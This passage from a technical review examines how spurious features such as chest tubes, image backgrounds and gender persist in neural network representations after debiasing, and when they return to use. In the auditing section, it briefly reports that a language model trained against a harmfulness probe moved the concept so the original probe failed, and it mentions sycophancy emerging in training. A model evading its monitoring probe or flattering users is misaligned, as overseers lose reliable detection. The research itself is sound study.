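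The cue does seem to spread, but this is weaker evidence against late correction than it looks. By definition, replacing activations at the cue's original location no longer works after lock-in, so the same kind of replacement should be expected to improve accuracy less after lock-in than before. Wang and Lu say that lock-in doesn't make the information irreversible. A head or a penalty that acts on a summary of the whole image doesn't depend on the cue staying in one place.

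Their results for Group DRO are also evidence against depth as the explanation. Group DRO trains every layer, yet the spurious feature's remaining influence on Waterbirds was 0.64, about the same as with a new head. The scale is not entirely clear, either. Scores are divided by the distance between the uncorrected model's two predictions, so that model should score exactly 1, but its reported score is 0.89.

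Evidence Reset also uses much more information than a retrained head. It trains on matched images with the cue removed and needs a mask showing where the cue is in every test image. For radiographs, that would mean outlining each tube and training on realistic versions of the images without the tubes. The frozen-encoder experiment by Fel and colleagues tests more directly whether late correction can work. The background passed through the entire encoder before any correction, and a linear head still classified more than 95% of the worst group correctly. That experiment used a different encoder and a different version of Waterbirds, so cues may be harder to separate at the end of other networks. An engineer with a small balanced set of images can check this by fitting a new head before trying to correct anything earlier in the network.

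## How an artifact left in the representation can return to use

After a model has been stopped from using a tube to make predictions, its representation still shows whether an image contains one. Only the particular weights learned in training keep the tube from affecting the prediction. The model could start using the artifact again if someone replaces the head, fine-tunes the whole network for another task, or runs the model on images that produce a stronger tube signal than the head's training images did.

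### A new head trained on the old data

In the two-coordinate example h = (c, a), a head fitted to balanced data puts no weight on the artifact. If another team fits its own head to the original data, where artifact and label agree in 90% of cases, the artifact's weight returns to 2.20.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested this on the language model RoBERTa. They fine-tuned it on data altered to reduce gender bias, froze it, and trained a new classification layer on the original, unaltered data. One task was to predict professions from the biographies used in earlier sections. They altered those data in three ways:

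- Subsampling drops biographies until each profession has as many men as women.
- Oversampling repeats biographies to reach the same balance.
- Scrubbing deletes first names and words such as "she" and "husband".

To measure bias, they computed how much more often the classifier recognised each profession in one gender than in the other, then correlated this gap with the share of women in the profession. To measure how easily a probe can extract gender, they used compression, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the gender labels without a probe, divided by the number needed with a probe trained on gradually more of the data. Compression is high when the probe learns gender quickly and accurately.

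| Training data | Compression | Bias before new head | Bias after new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling looked like by far the best correction, but most of its reduction in bias disappeared with the new head. After subsampling, gender was still almost as easy to extract from the representation as in the uncorrected model. Scrubbing made gender much harder to extract, and bias hardly changed with the new head. However, scrubbing had barely reduced this measure of bias, so there was little reduction to reverse.

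Orgad and colleagues conclude that compression predicts how much bias returns. The table supports this only loosely, since the subsampled and scrubbed models were equally biased in the end, although gender was about twice as compressible in one as in the other. Across all models and random seeds, compression explained 5% of the variation in this measure before the new head and 30% after. The share rose from 5% to 45% for the total size of the gaps, but fell from 35% to 5% for gaps in false positives. One kind of bias also stayed low after subsampling. The difference between men and women in what a predicted profession implies about the true one was 1.32 with the new head, compared with 9.70 for the uncorrected model.

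The second task was coreference resolution, working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person. The correction added copies of the training texts with male entities replaced by female ones. Before the correction, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 6.63 points higher on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes than on sentences that contradict them. The correction cut this difference to 2.30, and a new head trained on the original data raised it only to 3.67, leaving more than half of the reduction in place. Compression had fallen from 1.98 to 1.50, so the correction had changed the representation as well as the head.

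These experiments trained the new head on the least favourable data, with the original association intact. Gender would be much less useful to a head fitted to balanced data. For chest tubes, though, the unfavourable case is normal, because tubes and pneumothorax are correlated in almost any hospital's data.

### Debiasing that makes the artifact easier to read

Some methods for removing use make the artifact more decodable than it was before. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied natural language inference, where models tend to assume that a sentence follows from another if it repeats the same words. A common remedy trains a weak model that picks up such shortcuts, then trains the main model mostly on examples that the weak model gets wrong. One version uses the loss

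−(1 − p_b)^γ · log p_m,

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak and main models give the correct answer. Examples that the shortcut solves have p_b near 1 and hardly count. A larger γ discounts them more.

Mendelson and Belinkov tested BERT models on sentence pairs in which the second sentence is a word-for-word part of the first but doesn't follow from it. Ordinary fine-tuning on MultiNLI gave 6.5% accuracy, and the best correction raised this to 57.6%. They trained linear probes to detect whether one sentence was part of the other. With that correction, the probes' compression rose from 3.2 to 4.7 and their accuracy from 91.3% to 95.1%. Increasing γ from 1 to 4 made the property steadily easier to extract.

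They repeated the comparison on seven combinations of dataset and artifact. In six, methods that improved robustness more tended to leave the artifact easier to extract, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.76. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models. The exception was negation words in MultiNLI (−0.26), where some methods made the words easier to detect without improving accuracy on hard examples. On another dataset, two methods improved accuracy and made word overlap harder to extract. This kind of correction therefore often leaves the artifact easier to extract, but it can also work without doing so.

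One possible reason is that a model may need to detect an artifact to discount it. In the earlier layer (c + a, a), the head cancels the tube's contribution by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which only works if the second coordinate is accurate. Word overlap is also useful information about two sentences, though it doesn't settle whether one follows from the other. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that greater extractability isn't always bad, and they didn't fit new heads, so their results don't show how much of the shortcut would return. Orgad and colleagues found that corrections for gender sometimes raised extractability and sometimes lowered it.

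### Fine-tuning for another task

When engineers adapt a model to a new task, they usually replace the head and often train the other layers too. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain with a linear model why a shortcut can survive this. For logistic regression with weights w, the gradient from one example is

(σ(w·x) − y)·x,

where σ(w·x) is the predicted probability. Every update is therefore a multiple of some input x. If no image in the new dataset contains a tube, the tube coordinate is zero in every x, and its weight never changes. A head that started with a weight of 2 on the tube still has it afterwards. By the same argument, a head that started with zero keeps its correction.

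Salman and colleagues tested this in image networks by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, training networks on the modified dataset, and adapting them to other datasets without the square. They then added the square to test images and counted how many images the networks had classified correctly but now got wrong. These networks were more sensitive to the square than networks originally trained without it. The effect was weaker when all layers were trained during adaptation, and weaker still with other architectures.

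To break the association, they also tried target data in which the square appeared equally often in every class. Training the whole network on this data removed the excess sensitivity, but training only the head did not fully remove it. Training a new head on balanced data worked much better on Waterbirds (see the previous section), so its success seems to depend on the artifact and the network.

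Natural features gave similar results. One network learned to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which people appeared only with dogs. After fine-tuning on 485 new images of each animal without people, it was still highly sensitive to people. Another learned to classify faces as old or young from data made up mostly of old men and young women. It remained more likely to call men old even after researchers adapted it to a set with equal numbers of men and women of each age. Nobody had tried to correct the shortcuts that these networks had all learned, so the experiments show that a shortcut can persist through fine-tuning, not that a corrected one returns.

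Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, did start from corrected models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while reducing its bias, discarded the head, and fine-tuned the whole model on a second dataset with no further correction. For hate speech, the artifact was the mention of a group, such as "Muslim". For toxic language, it was African American English. They used two corrections:

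- A use penalty, which penalises the change in the prediction when a word associated with the artifact is removed.
- Adversarial removal, which tries to make the artifact undecodable.

The table shows accuracy on harmless text that contains the artifact, so every error is a false alarm. The hate-speech column uses news sentences that mention a group. The toxicity column uses tweets in African American English, nearly all of which are presumably harmless.

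| Training | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Second dataset only | 73.1% | 78.8% |
| First dataset uncorrected, then second | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| First dataset with use penalty, then second | 81.2% | 80.3% |
| First dataset with adversarial removal, then second | – | 81.2% |
| Use penalty on second dataset itself | 83.7% | 76.6% |

The corrections partly carried over to the second dataset. On hate speech, penalizing use of the spurious feature in the earlier training gave most of the benefit of applying the penalty directly on the second dataset, although results varied widely between runs. The adversarial method has no hate speech result because the classifiers it produced no longer worked.

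The toxicity column is the closest this literature has to a test of whether erasure or use removal lasts longer. Adversarial removal led by one point, but this is weak evidence for erasure because the lead depended on what else the first stage included. When Jin and colleagues trained the first model on toxicity and hate speech together, adversarial removal led by 1.1 points with one hate-speech dataset and trailed by 0.3 with another. They also didn't probe the representations, so the artifact may still have been decodable.

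Freezing the encoder to preserve a correction helped in one of Jin and colleagues' two hate-speech experiments and did harm in the other. In the harmful case, they froze the adversarially trained encoder and fitted only a new head. Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 64.8% on the tweets in African American English, and from 91.2% to 83.3% on ordinary test data from the second dataset. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder leaves the new head with too few useful features, so it relies on simple spurious ones.

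### Radiographs with text in the corner

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, tested chest X-rays on an image network pretrained on everyday photographs. Its layers contain attention heads, units that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the next layer (unlike the prediction head discussed so far). Before fine-tuning, one attention head concentrated on the top left corner, where hospitals often print text, in 123 of 200 X-rays. After the researchers fine-tuned every layer on 200 X-rays, it still did so in 121 of those 123. Because the head already focused on the corner before fine-tuning, this result does not show that fine-tuning brings shortcuts back.

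Nobody had corrected this network, so it can't show an artifact returning to use. Fine-tuning also put no pressure on it to change, because the text stayed in the images. Attention to the corner doesn't establish that the diagnosis depends on the text. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the attention head in a radiograph classifier, the prediction changed for 4.9% of the images where the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more heads raised those figures to 9.8% and 11.7%.

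They take this as evidence that the network stores the text redundantly in many places. The result is equally consistent with a classifier that barely uses the text. Comparing the classifier's predictions before and after editing the text out of the images would help decide between these explanations. They did edit the text out, but reported the effect on attention rather than on the diagnosis.

### Amplifying the remaining signal

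A corrected head may also fail without any retraining if it still gives the artifact a small weight and the artifact's signal grows. The Association Restoration Test, which Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, introduced in July, checks for this. It leaves the network unchanged, edits the representation, and passes the result to the original head. It has three steps:

1. **Find.** For each class, subtract the class average from the representations and remove half of the component along the direction that separates the classes. The association direction u is the difference between the averages with and without the artifact, scaled to length 1.
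2. **Gate.** Project the class's examples onto u. Keep the direction only if the two artifact groups lie more than half a standard deviation apart and each has at least 20 examples.
3. **Amplify.** Replace h by h + 2u(u·(h − μ)), where μ is the class average. This triples the example's distance from the class average along u.

Suppose a corrected head computes c + 0.2a, where c = Y + unit noise, a = Z, and the data are balanced. When the artifact disagrees with the label, its accuracy is Φ(0.8), or 79%. Tripling a changes the score to c + 0.6a and lowers accuracy on those examples to Φ(0.4), or 66%. It would not change the predictions of a head that puts no weight on a.

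Lu and Ji applied the test to ResNet-50 image networks. They compared retraining from scratch on balanced groups, fitting only a new head, training with Group DRO, and four methods adapted from machine unlearning, which normally tries to make a model forget particular training data. The adapted methods train the network to make the artifact unpredictable within each class, so they aim at a form of erasure.

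The corrections largely failed to remove the spurious feature from the representation. Within each type of bird, a linear probe detected the background with 85.0% accuracy after ordinary training and 84.6% on average after the corrections. The figures were 77.6% and 77.4% for sex in CelebA, and 95.1% and 95.2% for the background in SpuCoDogs, a set of small and large dogs photographed indoors and outdoors. For the networks with a new head, this was inevitable because the encoder hadn't changed.

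Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy before the test, then the points lost after amplification. A-NegGrad+ and A-SSD are two of the unlearning methods.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8% / 7.3 | 36.7% / 22.8 | 33.4% / 31.4 |
| Balanced retraining | 50.3% / 3.0 | 80.6% / 2.7 | 77.4% / 2.2 |
| New head | 81.3% / 9.2 | 81.7% / 24.5 | 86.0% / 11.4 |
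| Group DRO | 64.0% / 8.7 | 82.6% / 23.7 | 85.6% / 10.8 |
| A-NegGrad+ | 38.9% / 28.2 | 81.8% / 35.7 | 70.6% / 36.2 |
| A-SSD | 36.8% / 20.1 | 81.1% / 47.8 | 64.6% / 21.0 |

On CelebA, all six methods except ordinary training start with similar accuracy, around 81% or 82%. After amplification, the accuracy of balanced retraining hardly changes, while A-SSD loses more than half its accuracy. A failed attempt to erase the feature seems to leave a model more exposed than a method that only tries to stop the model from using it. A small loss doesn't always indicate a good correction, since ordinary training loses little on Waterbirds because its accuracy is already so low.

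The 9.2-point loss in worst-group accuracy for a new head on Waterbirds conflicts with another result in the same paper. Lu and Ji also report that, when the artifact disagrees with the label, the network with a new head follows the artifact 55.4% of the time, up 38.2 points from 17.2%. With only two classes, following the artifact on these images means getting them wrong, so average accuracy on them would be 44.6%. The worst group can't score above that average, but a 9.2-point loss would put it at 72.1%. One of the figures must be wrong, so the apparent robustness of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds is doubtful.

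To check that the losses came from the artifact, Lu and Ji amplified other directions. Random directions lowered worst-group accuracy by at most 0.2 points on average, and directions estimated from shuffled artifact labels lowered it by at most 1.2. The real association directions lowered it by 16.5 points on Waterbirds, 32.2 on CelebA and 28.3 on SpuCoDogs. Amplifying the direction that separates the classes also lowered worst-group accuracy by 18.0 points on Waterbirds, but it raised errors that follow the artifact by only 2.5 points, compared with 35.5 for the association direction. A rise in such errors is therefore better evidence of a restored shortcut than a loss of accuracy alone.

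The result depends on how much of the class direction the first step removes. On CelebA, the average loss was 38.7 points with none removed, 32.2 with half removed and 1.9 with all removed. This may mean that the shortcut acts through the same direction as the label, or that the test partly disturbs the label.

The test also creates a situation that real images may never produce. With an amplification factor of 0.25 instead of 2, the average loss on CelebA was 4.2 points. The test sets the association direction using each image's true label, which is unknown when a model is in use. Using the predicted label instead reduced the average losses to 13.2, 25.5 and 18.5 points. A large loss under this deliberate intervention therefore doesn't establish that the same failure will occur on new patients.

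A further experiment added date stamps to skin-lesion photographs, mostly of melanomas. Amplifying the stamp direction lowered the new-head method's accuracy by 31.8 points, while balanced retraining stayed largely stable. Lu and Ji also showed that this kind of weakness can sometimes be repaired without erasure. They retrained the head of the A-NegGrad+ network on original and amplified representations together. On SpuCoDogs, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.6% to 79.2%, and amplification then lowered it only to 74.8%. On CelebA, the retrained head withstood amplification, but its accuracy on unedited representations fell from 81.8% to 50.6%.

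### Whether a readable artifact predicts harm

Most of the evidence suggests that decodability is not a reliable sign of harm, so a probe alone is not enough to judge a correction. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared several debiasing methods and found that hiding a protected attribute in the representation doesn't necessarily make performance more equal across groups. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that a model's associations with protected attributes and its fairness on a task can be independent. A study of 19 language models, *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), found that measures of bias in representations don't necessarily correlate with bias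 on tasks, even after correcting for noise and mismatches between the measures.

Orgad and colleagues found that gender was far easier to extract from RoBERTa before fine-tuning (compression of 10.12) than from any of their fine-tuned profession models. Yet when they froze that model and trained only a head on subsampled biographies, the correlation between the gender gap and the share of women was 0.15, lower than for any of the fine-tuned models.

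Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a more direct test for medical images in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They train versions of a classifier that also predict an attribute such as age, and vary how this second task affects the shared encoder, so that some versions encode more of the attribute than others. If unfairness rises with the amount encoded, a shortcut is a plausible cause. They applied the test to radiology and dermatology and found cases where shortcuts didn't cause the unfairness. The test is more informative than a single probe because it measures how predictions change when the encoding changes. Achara and colleagues also cite an experiment on synthetic brain scans in which the network didn't use all the bias signals it encoded.

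These studies mostly concern a model's current behavior, but the risk that an artifact returns to use depends on how the model is later changed. Decodability is somewhat more informative about that risk. In the biographies, it predicted little of the variation in bias under the original head and more under a new one, though even then most of the variation remained unexplained.

How much a new head relies on the artifact also depends on how well the core feature predicts the label. In the two-coordinate example with 90% agreement, the best head was right on only 46% of the examples where the artifact disagreed with the label. If the core signal were three times as strong, with c = 3Y + unit noise, the best head would predict the sign of c + 0.37a and be right on 99.6% of those examples, even though the artifact would be as decodable and as strongly associated with the label as before.

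### Whether erasure prevents the return

Erasure protects against a new linear head if the encoder and the eraser stay fixed and the new data come from the same distribution. Under these conditions, the head can extract no more about the artifact than a linear probe could. A nonlinear head may still recover the artifact, and so may any head if the data distribution changes.

A hospital can verify that an artifact has been erased for its own patients, but it can't guarantee this for every population another hospital might have. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee equal rates of positive predictions across groups for every classifier built on it and every distribution of data, unless it maps every image to the same point. Any other representation must map some image with a tube and some image without one to different points. In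 a dataset of just those two images, a classifier that separates them also separates tube from no tube.

The protection is even weaker if the encoder is trainable. The tube is still visible in the image, and an eraser near the end of the network doesn't change the earlier layers that detect it. Further training can re-encode the tube in directions the eraser doesn't remove, as in the linear analysis in the previous section. If the next user removes the eraser, the model can use the original direction again without any re-encoding.

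Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, provide indirect evidence of how readily later layers pick up an artifact. Starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet, they trained the early layers on a version of Waterbirds with random backgrounds while training the later layers on a version in which the background almost always matched the bird. They compared the resulting increase in test error with the increase from training the whole network on the second version. The table is calculated from their layer-by-layer figures, with each network divided into six blocks.

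| Part trained on matching backgrounds | DeiT-Ti | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Head and one more block | 25% | 36% | 16% | 13% |
| Head and two more blocks | 50% | 63% | 67% | 76% |

On Waterbirds, a head trained on biased data added almost no shortcut error when the encoder had learned from random backgrounds. The biographies gave a different result, perhaps because the bird features were good enough that the background added little. But when two more blocks could also adapt, at least half of the shortcut returned in every network. Training had not encouraged the early blocks to encode the background for this task, but their output still contained enough background information for the later blocks to use. On CelebA, the head alone accounted for up to 17.5% of the increase in shortcut error.

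These networks had no eraser, and their layers trained together rather than one after the other, so they don't show how fast an erased artifact would return. Erasure might at least slow its return. Quirke and Belrose found that networks learned image classes more slowly after LEACE, though they erased information from the input data, not from a layer inside a trained network. The data used for further training may matter more than the earlier correction. Salman and colleagues found that further training on balanced data, with all layers trainable, removed the yellow-square shortcut without any erasure.

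A direct comparison of the two kinds of correction is missing. Researchers would make two copies of one biased model, then erase the artifact from the first and only stop the second from using it, until both had similar worst-group accuracy. They would check with linear and nonlinear probes that only the second copy still encoded the artifact. They would then give both copies the same further training, once with a frozen encoder and once with all layers trainable. The new data should include a set with the original association, a balanced set and a set without the artifact. After each stage, the researchers would change the artifact in test images and measure the effect on the predictions.

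Jin and colleagues came closest, but they did not check whether their adversarial method had erased anything. Orgad and colleagues replaced the head but corrected the model only by changing its training data, and none of the methods Lu and Ji tested succeeded at erasure. If the encoder is frozen, the erased copy should resist the old association better. If the whole network is trainable, it is unclear whether erasure would change how much of the shortcut returns or only how long it takes to return.

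## Reasons to keep the artifact readable

If an artifact such as the tube stays readable in the representation, the model can start using it again. But engineers can also test whether predictions change with the tube and set rules for when the model may use it.

### Auditing a corrected model

Suppose a hospital has corrected a pneumothorax detector to ignore tubes and wants to check a year later whether it still does, using new radiographs that have no tube labels. If the direction v still detects tubes, an auditor can replace one image's position along v with another's and see whether the score changes. Comparing average scores with and without a tube would not be enough, because patients with tubes have pneumothorax more often.

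If training has moved the artifact away from v, this check fails. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish five tests of readability, and each successive test lets the auditor change more of the original detector.

| Test | What the auditor may change | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Original direction | Nothing | The old detector still works |
| New linear probe | The direction | The layer still holds the artifact in linear form |
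| New nonlinear probe | The direction and the kind of probe | The layer still holds the artifact in some form |
| Another layer | The layer as well | The network still holds the artifact somewhere |
| Another model | Everything | The artifact is visible in the input or output |

An auditor who checks only the original probe can mistake a moved concept for an erased one. Fel and colleagues trained a language model to avoid harmful answers by penalising the harmfulness that a probe detected in its activations. After 400 updates, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87.

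On the version of Waterbirds without counterexamples, the original background direction survived some corrections and not others:

| Where the correction acted | Direction still worked | Direction fell to or towards chance |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, frozen encoder | All seven penalties | Projection, LEACE, INLP |
| Last layer, trainable encoder | Gradient penalty and two variants that add random noise | The most accurate penalties, projection, LEACE, INLP |
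| Ninth block, trainable encoder | All seven penalties (AUROC 0.98 to 1.0) | Projection, LEACE, INLP |

In the middle row, the corrections in the right-hand column removed the background from the last layer, as described earlier for gradient × input. The penalties that gave the best worst-group accuracy there also made this kind of audit impossible.

However, an auditor can often check whether a model relies on an artifact without reading the artifact from the representation. Anyone can see the background in a Waterbirds image, experts have outlined the tubes in CANDID-PTX, and hospital records list age and sex. The auditor can use this information to compare error rates between groups, or to edit the artifact out of the image and run the model again. If the eraser is placed after a frozen encoder, whoever runs the encoder can still read its original output. The auditing argument is therefore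 mainly a reason not to train the encoder itself to drop the artifact.

The case for keeping the artifact readable is stronger when the unwanted feature is hard to find in the data. Fel and colleagues studied a language model that became more sycophantic (more willing to give up a correct answer when a user objects) during training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. A language model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the pairs, and filtering the data helped little. Penalising the model's reliance on an internal direction for sycophancy kept the behaviour near its level before this training. The direction also remained a good detector of sycophancy, with its AUROC falling only from 0.981 to 0.931.

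### Rules that apply only in some cases

A tube is not a legitimate sign of pneumothorax, but a second head on the same encoder might be used to check whether the tube is in the right place. Erasing the tube feature would make that task impossible. Similarly, in the timestamp experiment described earlier, projecting out timestamps to correct the fish class also hurt the "digital clock" class.

Fel and colleagues tested how far one representation can support different classification rules, using a frozen DINOv3 image encoder and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For chainsaw images, they trained one head to rely on the saw and another to rely on the wood around it. Masking the saw lowered the first head's score by about 63%, and masking the wood raised it slightly. The second head's score fell by about 75% when they masked the wood and barely fell when they masked the saw. Pairs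 of heads for churches, parachutes and cassette players also relied mainly on their assigned parts of the image.

A rule can also depend on what else is in the image, as with the golf-ball head described earlier, which used the tee if there was one and the ball otherwise. If t is 1 when a tee is visible and 0 when it isn't, and b measures how clearly the ball shows, this rule corresponds to the score

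s = t + (1 − t)b.

The slope of s with respect to b is 1 − t, so the ball matters only when there is no tee. A linear head can't follow this rule because its slope is the same for every image. Fel and colleagues used heads with hidden layers and penalized reliance on the ball only in images where a sparse-autoencoder feature detected the tee. They did the same with watermarks. When a watermark was present, masking it lowered the score by about 33%, while masking the ball lowered the score by about 6%. On images without a watermark, the head behaved like one trained to use only the ball.

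For the English springer, a dog breed, the rule was to use the tongue when it is visible and the ears otherwise. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the score matched this rule, and masking tests supported the maps.

These rules all concern evidence for a single class, on easily classified images. A head that relies on watermarks is only a demonstration. The method also depends on the context feature being active on the right images. Erasure can be conditional too, as in the reactive correction that Bareeva and colleagues tested, but the artifact must stay readable at least until the detector has checked for it.

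### Using a spurious feature safely

A spurious feature may still be informative in a new setting, provided the model learns how it relates to the label there. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, propose a way to learn this without labels from the new setting. They call a feature stable if it predicts the label equally well everywhere, and unstable if its relationship with the label changes. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, works as follows:

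1. Train a predictor on the stable features, using data from several settings, and calibrate it so that its probabilities match actual frequencies.
2. In the new setting, use its probabilities as provisional labels for unlabelled examples.
3. Train a second predictor to estimate the provisional labels from the unstable features alone.
4. Correct the second predictor for errors in the provisional labels.
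5. Add the log-odds from the two predictors and subtract the log-odds of the label's base rate.

For step 4, let m be the average provisional label among examples with a given value of the unstable feature, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages among true positives and true negatives. The corrected probability of a positive label is

(m − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀).

The averages m₁ and m₀ can be estimated without true labels because the stable predictor is calibrated.

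For example, suppose the stable feature is right 75% of the time, so every provisional label is 0.75 or 0.25. Then m₁ is 0.625 and m₀ is 0.375. In the new setting, the artifact agrees with the label in 10% of cases. Among examples where the artifact suggests a positive label, m is 0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.4, and the formula gives 0.025/0.25 = 0.1, matching the true rate. The combined classifier treats the artifact as strong evidence for the opposite label and is right 90% of the time. In a simulation with these numbers, ordinary training reached 9.9% accuracy, a standard method that uses only stable features reached 74.9%, and Stable Feature Boosting reached 89.2%.

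The guarantee requires the stable and unstable features to be independent among examples with the same label, and the stable feature must predict the label at least slightly in the new setting. Independence does not seem strictly necessary, since the method reached 88.6% in a simulation that violated it. Gains were smaller on more realistic data. Adaptation added between 2 and 3 points on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all the methods performed similarly once properly tuned.

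Chest tubes probably violate the independence condition, because treatment changes how the lung looks. The method would also benefit patients who are already being treated, rather than those whose pneumothorax still needs to be found. With the frequencies in CANDID-PTX, the formula in step 5 would multiply the odds of pneumothorax by about 37 when a tube is present and by about 0.6 when it is absent. The ranking among untreated patients would stay the same, but the detector would miss more of them at a fixed threshold. The method makes more sense for Waterbirds, where the background is useful evidence if it is associated with certain birds in a new region.

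### The debate over demographic information in medical images

Encoders trained on chest radiographs also represent patients' age, sex and race, and some researchers propose removing this information. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023) applies the regression method mentioned earlier, which subtracts the part of the representation that these attributes linearly predict. For one encoder, the AUROC of a linear model predicting sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507. Diagnostic AUROC fell by 1.4% or less on one dataset and rose for one encoder on another.

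Weber and colleagues also report that, after the correction, the attributes had no linear influence on predicted diagnoses. This follows from the method, which repeats the regression on the test images using those patients' own attributes. Their measure of influence before the correction doesn't separate bias from real differences in disease rates. Being ten years older raised the predicted odds of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) by about half, which could be right if older patients have the condition more often.

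*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) argues that removing demographic information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. If disease rates differ between groups, predictions that are fully independent of group must include errors, as Zhao and Gordon's bound shows. Accurate predictions can themselves reveal a patient's group, and this becomes easier as the model predicts more diseases.

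Requiring independence only among patients with the same diagnosis avoids errors caused by different disease rates, but it can still hide differences in severity. Suppose 20% of sick patients in one group have severe disease and 80% in another. If the representation has the same distribution for sick patients in both groups, it must either omit severity or distort it, for example by representing three in four of the second group's severe cases as mild. That distortion would make the encoder treat similar patients from different groups differently, which is the kind of unfairness that removal was meant to prevent.

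Counterfactual invariance is also harder to define for sex than for a tube. A tube can be edited out of a radiograph, but it is unclear whether a "male version" of a woman's radiograph should change the shape of the torso, the size of the organs or the way the disease appears. Petersen and colleagues add that a model may benefit from learning the physical differences relevant to a diagnosis, which could help it serve patients who don't fit standard categories. They acknowledge that this picture is idealised, that invariance can help when a new population has no labels, and that a mild penalty may usefully limit how much a model encodes about demographics beyond what it needs.

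Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that removal can't improve on ordinary training without cost if the training and test data have the same distribution:

1. If removal takes out information that ordinary training would have kept, that information helped to predict the label in the training data.
2. If removal does no harm, the same information doesn't help to predict the label in the test data.
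3. Both can't be true of the same distribution.

The first step assumes that ordinary training keeps only useful information, but networks often keep more. Ravichander and colleagues found that a probe could recover verb tense even when it had no bearing on the task. An eraser might therefore remove demographic information without harming predictions, but if the model wasn't using that information, removing it wouldn't improve them either.

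Jones and colleagues tested adversarial removal of the attribute that distinguishes two groups, in 660 training runs on radiographs, skin images and eye images. When training and test data had the same distribution, removal left accuracy about the same or lowered it in both groups. They then introduced bias into one group's training data and tested on unbiased data. Removal helped that group only when the bias affected how its images looked and the attribute was easy to read from them. Removal had little benefit when the bias was in disease rates or labelling. When the attribute was hard to read, removal lowered accuracy in both groups, perhaps because the attribute shared features with the disease. The tube shortcut most resembles a difference in disease rates, so these results give little reason to expect that making a representation independent of the tube will improve diagnoses.

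Other evidence favours encoding less. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that models which encoded less demographic information were often fairer on data from new settings. They compared different models, so the result doesn't establish that removing the information would make a given model fairer. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used LEACE to remove sex, race and age from CheXpert representations. This reduced differences between age groups in how often a classifier called sick patients healthy. So removal can sometimes reduce unfairness, though a model that encodes demographics isn't necessarily unfair.

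### When other people train the heads

The case for leaving information in place holds only if whoever wants to prevent its use controls the head. A hospital that shares representations can correct its own pneumothorax detector, but not the heads that recipients train. He and colleagues describe a hospital that releases representations for one authorised task, recipients who train models for that task, and an attacker who wants to learn something else. The attacker could be a participating hospital that knows which of its own patients had tubes and trains a model on their representations to identify tubes in other hospitals' patients.

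Sharing representations instead of images gives patients limited privacy protection. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) predicted patients' recorded sex from shared representations of brain scans with balanced accuracy of 90.9% on one dataset and 95.5% on another (guessing would give 50%). They also found that an attacker with other scans might be able to link a released representation to a particular patient. If the hospital wants to keep an attribute private, it has to remove the information before release, and the conditional leakage described earlier shows that linear erasure may not be enough.

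Removing one attribute also doesn't make a release safe in other respects. Askari and Golnari tested whether an attacker could tell from a classifier's outputs which patients were in its training data. Erasing demographics made no difference to this risk, which depended much more on the type of classifier head. With RAD-DINO representations, the attack had an AUROC of 0.907 against a neural-network head and 0.694 against a linear one, although both heads diagnosed about equally well.

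The choice of eraser depends on which tasks recipients will use the representations for. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) reports that representations trained to be fair with one task label can produce unfair predictions on other tasks. On a health dataset, heads trained on these representations for weakly related tasks sometimes had larger gaps between groups in positive prediction rates than heads trained on uncorrected representations. Task-conditional LEACE is also designed for a single authorised task. A hospital that can't predict the recipients' tasks would need to hide the tube across all patients and accept the loss of accuracy. It can still keep the original representations for its own audits and for any head that needs to detect tubes.
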